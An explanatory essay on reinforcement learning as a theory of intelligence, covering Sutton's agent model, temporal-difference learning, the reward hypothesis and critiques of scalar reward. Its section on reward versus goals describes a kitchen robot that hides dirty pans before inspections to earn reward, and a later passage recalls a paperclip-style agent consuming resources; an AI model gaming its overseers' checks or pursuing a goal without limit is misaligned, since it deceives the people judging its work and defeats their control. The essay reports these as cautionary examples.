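# Goals, perception and learning in the reinforcement-learning view of intelligence

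## What does the reinforcement-learning view of intelligence claim?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a system can learn from the consequences of its actions to obtain more reward. Some of its researchers also treat it as an account of what a mind is. The best known of them is Richard Sutton, who invented several of the field's main methods and won the 2024 Turing Award. In the 2026 Sequoia Capital interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that learning is a central part of the mind, that a mind has to have a goal, and that perception matters as well. He thinks learning goes on for as long as an agent acts: "We always act and we learn." The current name for this is "continual learning", which he finds odd because he thinks all learning is continual.

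If a mind needs all of these things, a system that only predicts data, or only copies what people have done, has at most part of intelligence. Sutton estimates that large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, have roughly a quarter of it. His estimate is based on a fairly exact account of how an agent works, which is much older than the debate about chatbots.

Sutton's emphasis on goals draws on John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. The word "computational" excludes other things that help people achieve their goals, such as long arms and a full bank account. *Basic Questions*, the opening part of the same text, adds that people, many animals and some machines have intelligence, in varying kinds and degrees.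 In *Richard Sutton*, Patel's 2025 podcast interview with him, Sutton called having a goal the essence of intelligence and said that a system without one merely behaves.

McCarthy's definition mentions neither perception nor learning. For learning, Sutton quotes Alan Turing, who wanted a machine that can learn from experience. FutureLearn's *Alan Turing and imitation* traces this to a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, and reports that Turing also wanted the machine to interact with people and adapt to their standards. That is somewhat at odds with a view that plays down learning from people. In *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook of the field, Sutton and Barto (2018) quote Turing's 1948 design for a "pleasure-pain system". When the machine had no settled action, it would pick one at random and record it tentatively. A pain signal would cancel the tentative entries,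 and a pleasure signal would make them permanent. By 1952 Claude Shannon had a mechanical mouse that found its way through a maze by trial and error, although the learning took place in the maze, which held the memory in magnets and relays under its floor.

### Observation, action, reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions that affect what it observes next. Its environment is everything outside it that responds to its actions. At each step, the agent receives an observation, which is whatever data reach it at that moment, and a reward, which is a single number that measures how good the last step was for its goal. The agent then chooses an action, the environment changes partly as a result, and the cycle repeats for as long as the agent runs. The resulting sequence of observations, actions and rewards is the agent's experience.

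Sutton told Patel that an agent's knowledge also consists of statements about this stream, such as what will happen if the agent takes a certain action, or which events tend to follow others. An agent with this kind of knowledge can check its own beliefs without a teacher, by comparing each one with what happens next.

The framework is deliberately abstract. A step can be the instant in which a robot sends voltages to its motors or a decision about going to graduate school. The boundary between agent and environment need not match the boundary of a body. Sutton and Barto put everything the agent cannot change at will into the environment, which for a person includes muscles and sense organs. They also put the reward there, because it defines the task, and an agent that could set its own reward would have no task left. The agent may still know a lot about its environment, just as a person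 can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works without being able to solve it. An agent can also be a small part of a larger system. For example, it can be a program that monitors the charge in a robot's battery and sends commands to the rest of the robot.

The agent aims at a large return, which is the sum of its future rewards, usually with later rewards counted for less. Sutton and Barto write it as

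Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Gₜ is the return from step t onward, each R is the reward at one step, and γ (gamma), the discount, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 on the next step counts in full, while the same reward ten steps ahead counts for 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. With γ at 0, only the next reward counts, so the agent will take a small reward now even if that prevents it from getting larger ones later. Discounting also keeps the sum finite for an agent that never stops. An endless run of rewards of 1 adds up to 10 when γ is 0.9. The return equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step, and much of the field's mathematics starts from that identity. Any goal the agent is to pursue has to be expressed through rewards, and Sutton and Barto call the assumption that every goal can be expressed this way the reward hypothesis.

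### The parts of the agent

Sutton (2022) proposed in *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker* that an agent of this kind has four main parts. They communicate through the state, which is the agent's running summary of its past observations and actions. He calls this a common model because he tried to include only ideas that psychology, neuroscience, economics, control theory and artificial intelligence already share under different names. For example, psychologists describe an organism that receives stimuli and sends responses, while control engineers describe a controller that sends signals to a plant. He left out vision, language, three-dimensional space and other agents because he considers them specific to our world rather than part of decision making in general.

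| Part | Takes in | Puts out | Learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Previous state, last action, newest observation | New state | Sutton names no signal; designers often fix this part in advance |
| Policy | State | Action | Rises and falls in value, met in experience or in planning |
| Value function | State, or a state and an action | Predicted return | Temporal-difference errors |
| Transition model | State and a possible action | Predicted next state | What followed when the agent acted |

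Perception builds each new state from the last one, so the agent never has to reprocess its whole history. In programs that play Atari video games, the state may be just the last four video frames and the most recent action. Perception and the policy, the rule for choosing an action in each state, must both be fast because together they determine the agent's reaction time. Sutton compares the value function to an intuition because its assessment comes quickly and without reasons, though it may be based on long experience.

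The transition model lets the agent plan without acting in the world. The agent tries out actions in the model, rates the predicted outcomes with its value function, and shifts its policy toward the actions that lead to good ones. Many researchers would call the transition model a world model, a term for any internal representation that lets a system predict the world. Sutton avoids the term here because much of what an agent knows about its world is in its perception. A chess player who sees threats and pawn structure on a board has used a lot of knowledge before predicting anything.

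Much of the view depends on the last column of the table, where the 2022 paper gives little detail. Sutton acknowledges that all four parts must involve learning and that he described learning only for the policy, and only in general terms. He supplied some of the rest in conversation with Patel, who had asked whether reward alone could carry enough information for an agent to learn everything a new employee learns on the job. Sutton answered that the agent learns from all of its data. The transition model in particular learns from what the agent did and what it then observed, and reward is only a small part of that. He still does not specify a training signal for perception. The natural one would be the errors of the other three parts, since he defines a good state by its usefulness to them.

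He also lists things the model leaves out, such as exploration and curiosity, and notes that few agents have fully developed versions of all four parts. So the common model describes a complete agent that researchers might aim for, rather than most of the machines they have built.

### The temporal-difference error

A chess player may make forty moves before finding out whether they have won, and then has to work out which moves deserve the credit. Marvin Minsky named this the credit-assignment problem in 1961, and Sutton and Barto write that all the methods in their book are in some sense attempts to solve it.

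A designer could simply hand out rewards for captures along the way. Sutton and Barto warn against that, because an agent with a reward for taking pieces may learn to take pieces and lose the game. The reward should come only for winning. What does change during the game is the agent's prediction of winning, and the temporal-difference error measures that change:

error = reward + discount × next value − current value

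The temporal-difference error is δₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ), where V(S) is the value of a state. The reward plus the discounted value of the next state is a new estimate of the return, made one step later with the information from that step. It replaces the current estimate, V(Sₜ).

Suppose a win brings a reward of 1 and any other outcome brings 0, so that a position's value is the predicted chance of winning. A player in a position valued at 0.5 makes a capture that leads to one valued at 0.7. No reward has arrived and there is no discounting, so the error is 0 + 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2. The positive error reinforces the move, making the policy more likely to choose it in that position. The value function also changes, moving the old position's value a fraction of the way toward the new estimate. If this fraction, called the step size, is 0.1, the value rises from 0.5 to 0.52. Sutton used the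 same example, without the numbers, to explain to Patel how somebody with a ten-year goal, such as building a company, can learn from this week's progress.

The value function can be wrong. Suppose the capture was a mistake, and the opponent's reply drops the estimated chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.3. The next error is then −0.4, which lowers the estimate for the position after the capture from 0.7 to 0.66. When the same capture comes up again, its error will be +0.14 instead of +0.2.

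Sutton and Barto admit that a temporal-difference learner learns "a guess from a guess", and they use an example to show why this is more reasonable than it sounds. A driver leaves the office and expects to be home in 30 minutes. Five minutes later he reaches his car, notices rain and expects another 35, so his first estimate now looks 10 minutes too low. The highway goes well, which takes 5 minutes off. A slow truck adds 5, then 3 more, and he arrives after 43 minutes. These errors sum to 13 minutes, the gap between the first estimate and the actual time. A learner that waits for the outcome makes the whole correction after the journey ends, whereas a temporal-difference learner can revise its estimate of the travel time from the office while the driver is still behind the truck.

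They also compared the methods on a toy problem whose right answers they could work out. A walker starts in the middle of a row of five states and steps left or right at random until it leaves the row, with a reward of 1 for leaving on the right. The true values of the states run from 1/6 to 5/6. Averaged over 100 runs, temporal-difference learning had a consistently smaller error than the method that waits for each walk to end. Mathematicians have proved that temporal-difference learning converges on the right values for a fixed policy, at least in the simple case where the agent keeps a table with one entry per state. When the book appeared in 2018, nobody had proved that it is faster in general.

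### Other signals to learn from

Kinds of learning differ mainly in the signal that corrects the learner. In supervised learning, each example comes with the correct output, and the signal is the difference between that output and the learner's, as when a program answers "dog" for a photograph labeled "wolf". Sutton and Barto call this feedback instructive, because it gives the right answer whatever the learner did. Reward is evaluative, because it measures how good the agent's action was but doesn't show whether another action would have been better.

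Unlike a supervised learner, the agent must therefore try other actions to find out about them, and each trial takes a turn it could have spent on an action that already works. Sutton and Barto measured this trade-off on 2,000 random problems. Each was a choice among ten levers with different average rewards, like a row of slot machines, and each method had 1,000 pulls per problem. An agent that always pulled the lever with the best record so far received about 1 per pull, when the best possible was about 1.55. It found the best lever in only about a third of the problems. In the others, the best lever had given low rewards on its first few pulls, and the agent never went back to it. An agent that chose at random one time in ten did better in the end, although its random pulls kept it from choosing the best lever more than 91 per cent of the time.

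Self-supervised prediction is learning to predict one part of the data from another, such as the next word from the words before it. The data already contain the answer, so nobody has to write labels, and the signal is the gap between the predicted word and the actual one. Imitation learning is learning to act by copying recorded behaviour. Its signal is the action the demonstrator took in each situation. It has the same form as supervised learning, with the demonstrator's choice in place of the correct answer, so the learner can pick up the demonstrator's mistakes along with the skill.

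Pretraining is the first and largest phase of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. The training signal is self-supervised prediction, but text is also a record of what people did, so the same computation fits two descriptions, and people disagree over which to use. Patel suggested that predicting the next word and adjusting to the surprise is prediction in the plainest sense. Sutton replied that the next word is what the model ought to say, so it is an action to copy, not something the world produced in response to what the model did.

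The kind of agent Sutton describes also does a lot of self-supervised prediction. Its transition model learns by predicting what comes next and comparing the prediction with what happens. The difference is that its data include its own actions, so it can produce the cases it is unsure about. Everyone in this dispute accepts that minds predict, but they disagree about whether prediction is enough and where the data should come from.

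### A maze with the parts taken out

A made-up example shows what the components contribute. A small robot starts at the foot of a T-shaped maze, next to a lamp that is equally likely to be red or green. Red means the food is in the left arm, and green means it is in the right. The robot cannot see the lamp from the junction. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the food and 0 for reaching the empty arm. Either way, the run ends and the robot returns to the start, keeping only what it has learned. After enough practice, the value of turning left after red is close to 1, the value of turning right after red is 0, and the robot finds the food nearly every time.

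Without its memory of the lamp, the robot gets the same observation at the junction on every run, so it has a single state there and a single rule for it. Always turning left, always turning right and tossing a coin each succeed half the time. More practice cannot help, because the robot has lost the one fact that separates the two cases.

If the robot gets its memory back but the reward is removed, it can still build a perfect transition model, in which going left after red leads to food. But every return is 0, so every choice has the same value and the robot has no reason to go to the food.

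In the next case, the robot has its reward again and a perfect policy, but it can no longer learn. It succeeds on every run as long as red means left, and if the maze never changed, learning could not improve its results. But if somebody swaps the meanings of the colours, the robot fails on every run after that. It then does worse than the robot with no memory, which still finds food on half its runs.

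A robot that keeps learning can recover, though it takes a while. The run ends at the end of the arm, so there is no next state to value, and the temporal-difference error is the reward minus the current value. With a step size of 0.1, each failure reduces the old choice's value by a tenth, from 1 to 0.9, then to 0.81, and to about 0.098 (0.9²²) after 22 failures. The new choice, turning right after red, starts at 0. One exploratory try that finds the food raises it to 0.1, just above the old choice's value, and the robot switches. After 21 failures the old choice would still have been ahead, at about 0.109. The robot has to relearn its choice after green separately, because it keeps separate values for the two colours.

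If the robot never explores, it never switches. The old choice's value shrinks toward 0 without reaching it, while the new choice's value stays at 0, so the robot always rates the old choice slightly higher. This robot is learning, in the sense that its value for the old choice keeps changing, but it behaves exactly like the frozen one.

More exploration helps the agent switch to the new choice sooner. Two exploratory successes raise the estimate for the new choice to 0.19, and the estimate for the old choice falls below that after 16 failures. A larger step size also helps. At 0.5, one success with the new choice and two failures with the old one are enough, but a single odd result can then change an estimate a lot. With any constant step size, the estimates never fully converge, which Sutton and Barto consider an advantage when the task keeps changing.

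The frozen robot keeps failing only because its state is erased after each run. If its state carried over, a fixed rule such as "after a failure, reverse the meaning of the lamp" would let it handle the swap at once, without any change to its policy. People disagree about whether that counts as learning. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and his co-founder at the company Oak Lab, told Sequoia Capital that giving a language model more context changes its state, but that the model still needs to be able to change its weights, the stored numbers that training adjusts. By that usage, the robot with the fixed rule adapts but does not learn. The distinction may not matter to someone who cares only about getting the food.

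The maze needs every component only because of how it is set up, so it doesn't show that other tasks need them all. If the lamp were visible from the junction, memory would add nothing, and if the colours never changed their meaning, a hand-written policy would be enough. Sutton's reply is what he calls the big world hypothesis, that the real world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent will always meet something it has to adjust to.

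### A definition, a necessary condition or a bet

The statement "a mind needs a goal, perception, action and learning" can be a definition, a claim about what is possible, or advice on what to build. Sutton moves between these meanings, sometimes within a few minutes of a talk, and evidence about one may be useless for judging another.

Read as a definition, the sentence settles what the word "intelligence" covers. Sutton was using it this way when he told Patel that a system without goals is not intelligent. No experiment can refute a definition, but we can ask whether it sorts the clear cases sensibly and whether anyone can apply it. Sutton himself raised a difficulty with applying it. According to *Rich Sutton*, Matuschak's notes on a 2016 essay by Sutton, the essay takes up McCarthy's definition and asks whether a thermostat has a goal. If it does, very simple devices can count as intelligent.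 If it does not, the definition needs an account of goals that McCarthy did not supply. The definition is also a limited guide to what a machine can do, since a machine without a goal would not count as intelligent even if it could prove hard theorems.

Read as a necessary condition, the sentence is an empirical claim that nothing can reach a certain level of ability without these components. One clear counterexample would refute it. Testing it requires a measure of ability that does not already mention the components, such as examinations passed or jobs done, because otherwise the sentence becomes a definition again. Sutton made a claim of this kind to Sequoia Capital when he said that nobody could get PhD-level expertise out of something that no longer learns at all.

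The claim also has to be about goals, perception, action and learning, not the four parts of the common model, because Sutton does not treat all four parts as necessary. In their textbook, he and Barto describe a model of the environment as optional and say that value functions are not strictly necessary either. Evolutionary methods, for example, never estimate a value. They run many fixed policies, keep the ones that collect the most reward, vary them at random and repeat. A component might also be necessary without anybody having to design it, if training for some other purpose happened to produce it, so a proof that minds need goals would not by itself show that engineers must build them in.

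The engineering bet is a forecast that machines built around these components will outdo machines built on human examples. Sutton told Patel that he expects systems that learn from experience to perform much better and scale much further, and he and Javed founded Oak Lab to build them. Testing the forecast requires comparing what both kinds of system can do on the same tasks, at similar cost, over a number of years. A single impressive language model or game-playing program would not settle it. The forecast also has stronger and weaker versions. Sutton told Patel that trying to get by without a goal is starting in the wrong place, and that in practice starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly. Javed sounded more relaxed when he spoke to Sequoia Capital, saying that people could do as much pretraining as they want and that his big disagreement is with stopping the learning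 afterwards.

A person can accept one of these claims and reject another. Someone may agree with McCarthy about the meaning of "intelligence" and still think that the easiest way to build a machine that achieves goals is to start with a huge amount of text. Someone else may see no reason to include goals in the definition and still expect agents that learn by doing to succeed. Sutton's favourite evidence, the way squirrels and other animals learn, strengthens the case for learning from experience by showing that one kind of capable mind learns that way, but it doesn't rule out other kinds.

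## What counts as having a goal?

Sutton put forward the reward hypothesis in 2004. It equates "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" with maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives (Taha quotes Sutton's full wording in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*). "Expected" means averaged over chance, so a policy that collects 10 half the time and nothing otherwise counts the same as one that always collects 5.

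Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, as McCarthy thought, and every goal can be expressed as maximizing reward, then solving reinforcement learning is enough to build artificial intelligence. If some goals can't be expressed this way, the framework leaves out part of what minds do.

### The squirrel and the pebble collector

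Sutton also co-wrote *Reward is enough* (Silver et al., 2021), which makes the more ambitious proposal that the abilities we associate with intelligence arise because they help an agent get reward. The reward hypothesis concerns which goals a reward can express, while this proposal concerns what happens to an agent that pursues a single reward in a complicated world.

The main example is a squirrel whose reward is being less hungry. To keep its hunger down, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to hide them, remember those places, and mislead other squirrels about them. Perception, motor control, planning, memory and some social intelligence would all serve one goal.

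"Reward is enough" (2021) suggests that maximising reward explains features of perception that the usual training on labelled pictures misses. How harmful it is to mistake a crocodile for a log depends on whether the animal making the mistake is walking or swimming, and turning to check for a predator takes energy and time. The paper also treats language as a kind of action. Somebody who calls "fetch" to a dog gets an object brought nearer, and somebody who understands a warning avoids harm. The paper grants that predicting text had brought significant success with language by 2021, but doubts that it would be enough for using language to achieve goals.

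They also suspect that the choice of reward hardly matters. An agent that gets a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects might start by learning to recognise pebbles. To collect as many as possible, it might eventually study tides, persuade people to help and found a pebble company.

The argument has three steps. First, in a rich enough environment, an agent needs a certain ability to get a high reward. Second, any behaviour that gets a high reward there must therefore include that ability. Third, a good enough learner will find such behaviour. The second step follows from the first, so the argument depends on whether the first and third are true.

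The first step of the argument holds for some abilities but is doubtful for others. Squirrels avoid hunger without grammar, and many organisms survive with very little perception. A pebble-collecting agent might find a good beach and stay there. Its designer could object that a company would collect more pebbles, but no real agent reaches the maximum, and learning may stop at a simple strategy that does fairly well.

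The last step goes from claiming that abilities could arise to claiming that they will. Silver and colleagues mostly write that abilities "may" or "could" emerge, but they also say that abilities which the environment repeatedly demands "must ultimately be produced in the agent's behaviour". This stronger claim depends on the agent being able to keep adjusting its behaviour to improve its reward, and that ability is in doubt. An agent can stop improving while more reward is still available, as the one that always pulled the lever with the best record usually did. Silver and colleagues call their claim about learning agents a conjecture, give no guarantee about how much experience a learner would need, and accept that one can construct environments where learning fails.

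Some knowledge also has to exist before learning starts. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn about lions. Silver and colleagues attribute that knowledge to evolution, or to the designer in the case of a machine. Reward can therefore be enough to explain what the gazelle knows only if we count its ancestors' reproductive success as reward.

The best evidence in *Reward is enough* is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of 0 on every move until the last, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It found new openings and learned to balance attack against defence without a separate objective for either, and the same method worked for chess and the Japanese game shogi. So one simple reward can produce many skills, at least in a game with fixed rules, though the paper acknowledges that such examples are far narrower than the natural world.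 TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) criticises the paper for repeatedly asserting that known solutions are consistent with reward instead of offering specific evidence. That criticism is fair for the squirrel example but not for AlphaZero. Lecture slides from McGill University call the paper a thought experiment, which seems about right for everything outside the games.

### Five conditions on a preference

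Bowling and colleagues asked exactly which goals a reward can express. They defined a goal as a preference between histories, which are whole sequences of observations and actions, or between lotteries that yield one history or another. They then worked out the five conditions under which some reward function ranks all of these the same way as the preference. The first four can be explained using fruit as an example.

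*Completeness* requires a judgement about every pair of options. Given an apple and a banana, you may prefer either one or be indifferent, but you can't have no view. Someone who can't compare justice and mercy violates this condition.

*Transitivity* rules out circular preferences. If you prefer an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate, you must prefer the apple to the chocolate.

*Independence* concerns gambles. Suppose two coins are equally likely to land heads. One pays an apple on heads and the other pays a banana, while both pay chocolate on tails. If you prefer apples to bananas, you should prefer the apple coin, however likely heads is.

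*Continuity* applies when you rank the banana between the apple and the chocolate. It requires that a gamble between the apple and the chocolate, at some chance of winning the apple, is exactly as good to you as the banana. This break-even chance turns the ranking into a scale. If the apple has a utility of 1 and the chocolate 0, and you break even at a 60 per cent chance of the apple, the banana has a utility of 0.6.

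The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that these four conditions hold exactly when the preference amounts to maximising expected utility. The designer can then easily turn utility into reward by setting the reward at each step to the change in utility. But that reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, so an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

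Bowling and colleagues added a fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*, to obtain a reward that depends only on the latest step. Take two possible futures, A and B, and put the same step t in front of both. The difference in utility between them must shrink by a factor γ(t) that depends on the step and not on the futures:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

If A is better than B by 10 and γ(t) is 0.9, then t followed by A must be better than t followed by B by 9. Now let B be the empty future, with a utility of 0, and write r(t) for the utility of the step t alone. The equation becomes

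u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(A)

The return obeys this identity. Bowling and colleagues proved that a preference meets all five conditions if and only if a reward and a discount of this kind exist. The discount is derived from the preference and can differ from step to step.

The theorem makes the reward hypothesis conditional, so the debate turns to goals that break the conditions. Bowling and colleagues discuss a self-driving taxi, illustrated here with made-up numbers. The taxi should carry as many passengers as it can while using at most 10 units of battery a day on average. Plan A carries 10 passengers a day and uses 10 units. Plan B carries 14 but uses 12, which is over the limit, so A is better. Now suppose that under either plan, a coin toss each day decides whether the taxi stays in the garage. Plan A then averages 5 passengers and 5 units, and plan B averages 7 passengers and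 6 units. Both are now within the limit, so B is better. Mixing each plan with the same alternative reversed the preference, which violates independence.

Bowling and colleagues conclude that constraints of this sort do not always fit their notion of a goal. This is consistent, but it protects the reward hypothesis by narrowing the meaning of "goal", and many people run households and companies on average budgets. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes more generally that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must give up goals whose values cannot be compared or measured on a common scale.

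Psychologists have also found that people's choices often violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Bowling and colleagues have a better answer to this. They distinguish a goal from the behaviour of somebody pursuing it, since a chess player who wants to win can still blunder.

### The same lever in both rooms

A year before that theorem, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) showed that some simple tasks cannot be expressed by a Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation and action. In the paper, a designer, Alice, has a task in mind for a learning agent, Bob. She divides his possible policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, then looks for a reward function that gives every acceptable policy a higher value than every unacceptable one.

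Suppose a robot named Bob alternates between a red room and a green room, regardless of its actions. Each room has a lever that Bob can push up or pull down. The task is to do the same thing in both rooms, so "always up" and "always down" are acceptable, but the two policies that use a different action in each room are not.

Suppose Alice finds a reward function under which both acceptable policies are optimal. Then up is a best action in the red room, since "always up" is optimal, and down is a best action in the green room, since "always down" is optimal. The robot's action in one room doesn't affect the rewards available in the other, so it can go up in red and down in green without losing any reward. This mixed policy is therefore also optimal, even though it is not acceptable under the task.

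Alice can't escape by letting one acceptable policy score higher than the other. Let the rewards in the red room be a for up and b for down, and those in the green room c for up and d for down. Over one round that starts in red, the policies earn:

- always up: a + γc
- always down: b + γd
- up in red, down in green: a + γd
- down in red, up in green: b + γc

Later rounds repeat these amounts with the same discounting for all four policies. The amounts for the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + γ(c + d), and so do those for the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies beat both of the others, their total would have to be larger.

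Abel and colleagues proved the same result for the reverse case, in which the agent must take a different action in each state. They also mention a grid task in which the agent may pick any direction but must always move that way. To see how common such tasks are, they drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, 200 sets at a time. Under nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward function, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also found an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward function when one exists and reports when none does.

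Including the robot's last action in its state solves the problem, because Alice can then give it a reward of 1 whenever it repeats that action. Bowling and colleagues trace the original failure to their fifth condition, because the robot's earlier action changes which future Alice prefers. She wants it to go up in the green room if it went up in the red room, and down if it went down.

They give a similar example with risk. An agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and can then choose another 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, while choosing the opposite of what it first received always gives a total of 1. A cautious enough designer would prefer the guaranteed 1, but the agent can guarantee it only by remembering what it first received. The goals a reward can express therefore depend on what the state contains, so a good account of goals needs a good account of perception.

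### One number for several aims

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, a direct response to Silver and colleagues, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue that intelligence involves conflicting aims, and that combining them into one number restricts what an agent can do. Silver and colleagues had written that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that some good compromises don't get the highest score under any weighting.

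Suppose a car can take a route that scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, one that scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, or a compromise that scores 4 on both. If the two scores are averaged with equal weights, each extreme route gets 5 and the compromise gets 4. Any other weighting raises one of the extremes above 5 and leaves the compromise at 4, so the compromise never scores highest, although many passengers would choose it.

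No weighted sum works in this example, but the designer can still use a single number. If the reward at the end of the trip is the lower of the two scores, the compromise gets 4 and the extremes get 0. A strict order of priorities is harder to handle. If any gain in safety, however small, outweighs any gain in speed, there is no break-even point between them and continuity fails. Bowling and colleagues accept this, and note that dropping continuity leads to utilities with several dimensions. Whether a strict order is a serious counterexample depends on whether anyone has such priorities, and people who say that safety comes first still accept the risk of driving to the shops.

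A reward with several components can express more than a single number can. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proved that such rewards can characterise every set of deterministic policies apart from degenerate cases. Bowling and colleagues reply that the extra power requires violating at least one of their conditions, but this is not a drawback for somebody who already doubts those conditions.

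The two sides also disagree about which problem is the general one. Silver and colleagues see learning with several objectives as a special case whose solutions will not carry over to other problems. Vamplew and colleagues answer that one reward is the special case, since a system that handles any number of rewards can handle one. They also argue that an agent that receives speed and safety as separate signals can learn about both and change its behaviour almost at once when their relative importance changes. If it receives only the total, it has no record of what each contributed.

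They also point to animals, which have to respond to pain immediately but can leave hunger, for example, for hours or days, and which must also deal with thirst and much else. Regulating salt alone involves taste receptors, signals from the gut and detectors of blood concentration. They say the brain may put all of this on a common scale, but the weights change, since food is worth more to a hungry animal. The changing weights are only weak evidence against a single reward, because hunger can be part of the state, and a reward for eating that rises with hunger is still a single number.

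Their safety argument is independent of the mathematics. They compare an agent that will do anything for more pebbles to a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine consumes all available resources to make paperclips. They would rather have systems that keep the aims separate, so that people can inspect the trade-offs and the system can refer unfamiliar ones to a person. They doubt designers would get a single number right the first time, even if it could express everything the designers care about.

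### Reward, wish or representation

So far, "goal" has meant a reward signal, a designer's wish or an agent's internal preference, and these can differ. In Silver and colleagues' other example, a kitchen robot gets its reward for cleanliness, which a person judges by occasional inspection. The designer wants a clean kitchen, but a robot that hides the dirty pans just before each inspection gets the same reward as one that washes them. After training, a robot with a fixed policy may contain nothing that represents either cleanliness or reward.

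Abel and colleagues treat reward as a language Alice uses to tell Bob what to do, and they distinguish it from the task she has in mind. They prove that even when some reward function expresses a task in each of several environments, there may be no single one that expresses it in all of them. Alice may therefore have to rewrite the reward when she moves Bob to a new environment, but she still wants the same thing, and it would be odd to say that her goal had changed.

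Abel and Ho (2026) developed the comparison with language in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. If Alice doubles every reward, Bob's best policies stay the same, so two reward functions can mean the same thing, just as two sentences can. They conclude that reward belongs to the syntax of a goal, the form in which somebody writes it down, and that the goal's meaning is a preference over ways of behaving.

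They also stress that goals combine. Somebody who wants to run a marathon and avoid injury will still train, but will increase the distance gradually. Behaviours are harder to combine. A rat might know the best route to a big cheese via a small blue one, and another route via a small pink one. If it averages the two routes, it may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. It needs to combine the goals first and then plan a route, which would be hard for an agent that stores only finished policies.

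Abel and Ho mention work by Davidson and colleagues, who treat goals as programs that produce rewards. A child's game could be such a program. The child bounces a ball off the wall, scores a point for catching it before it lands, and starts again after a miss. The program's output is still a number, so this is compatible with Sutton's hypothesis, but the program has parts that someone can reuse or change, and it can keep track of what has happened. The two-lever task takes one line of code, which compares the current action with the last one and gives a reward if they match.

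A goal may also affect what an agent notices. In most reinforcement learning, a designer first decides what the states are and then attaches rewards to them. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, propose that the goal determines the states. If you only want to get to the park, you can treat all the routes there as equivalent. If you also want coffee on the way, the routes fall into two groups, those that pass your favourite café and those that don't. Amir and colleagues call each group a telic state, from the Greek word for an end or purpose, and formally define it as a group of probability distributions over experiences. The idea draws on the seventh-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who held that we class different objects together, for example as cups, because they serve the same purpose.

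On this account, what an agent should perceive depends on its goal. A person crossing a busy road needs to notice the signal, and the same person hailing a taxi needs to notice which taxis are free. A robot has a reason to remember which way it last moved a lever only if its task is like the one with the levers. This is still a theoretical proposal, and it leaves out much of the difficulty by assuming that the agent already has a fixed model of its environment.

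Psychologists can test whether the agent itself has a goal. They let a rat learn where the water is in a maze, then move the water. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, they take this as evidence that it was acting on a goal. If it keeps going there, it was probably acting out of habit. The frozen robot in the T-shaped maze would fail this test, because it keeps turning into the wrong arm after somebody swaps the colours. Its designer had a goal, and reward shaped its policy, but the policy itself is a habit.

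### Curiosity and other inner rewards

Animals explore and play even when nobody is rewarding them, which psychologists call intrinsic motivation. Rewards that come from within the animal still fit the reinforcement-learning framework, because it treats signals from an animal's own body as coming from outside the agent. Silver and colleagues allow for an internal reward that differs from the designer's goal but serves it.

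An inner reward usually serves to speed up learning. Vamplew and colleagues give taste as an example. A nutrient's benefits arrive long after the meal, but a pleasant taste rewards the animal as it eats. Curiosity can work in a similar way. Suppose the robot in the maze gets a small bonus whenever its transition model makes a wrong prediction. It will then visit places that its model predicts poorly, and it may find food it would otherwise have missed.

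But if a television in one arm shows random static, the robot can never learn to predict the picture, so the bonus never runs out and the robot may stay there and go hungry. The designer could instead give the bonus for improvement in the predictions, and the static would soon stop earning it. As with the chess program rewarded for captures, a reward meant only to help with a goal can take the goal's place.

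Amir and colleagues think the standard framework has difficulty explaining curiosity, play and care for others, because it relies on a scalar reward supplied from outside. This counts against outside rewards, but it is little evidence against the reward hypothesis, which doesn't specify where the reward comes from. We can suppose that a child's brain rewards play, but we can suppose the same about anything else she does. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that a reward can in principle be chosen to fit any behaviour. By that standard, even a stone rolling downhill has a goal, because its motion fits a reward for descending. If "having a goal" is to exclude anything, it must require more than behaviour that fits a reward function.

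### A thermostat and a weather forecaster

According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, we are justified in assuming that a system has beliefs and goals and acts sensibly on them if the assumption helps us predict what the system does. He called this way of treating a system the intentional stance. Hardly anyone can work out a chess program's next move from its code, but anyone who assumes that it is trying to win can predict that it will take an undefended queen. According to Matuschak, Sutton adopted Dennett's idea in 2016 and described having a goal as a property of a system's interaction with an observer.

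That fits awkwardly with his later statement that having a goal is the essence of intelligence. An engineer who could follow every step of the chess program would not need to assume that it was trying to win, and it would be strange if the program were less intelligent when she was the one observing it. A defender of Dennett can answer that the pattern in the program's moves is still there for her to use, even if she doesn't need it.

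In his interview with Patel, Sutton added that a goal has to concern changing the world. He did not count predicting text as a goal, because the prediction does not influence the text that comes next.

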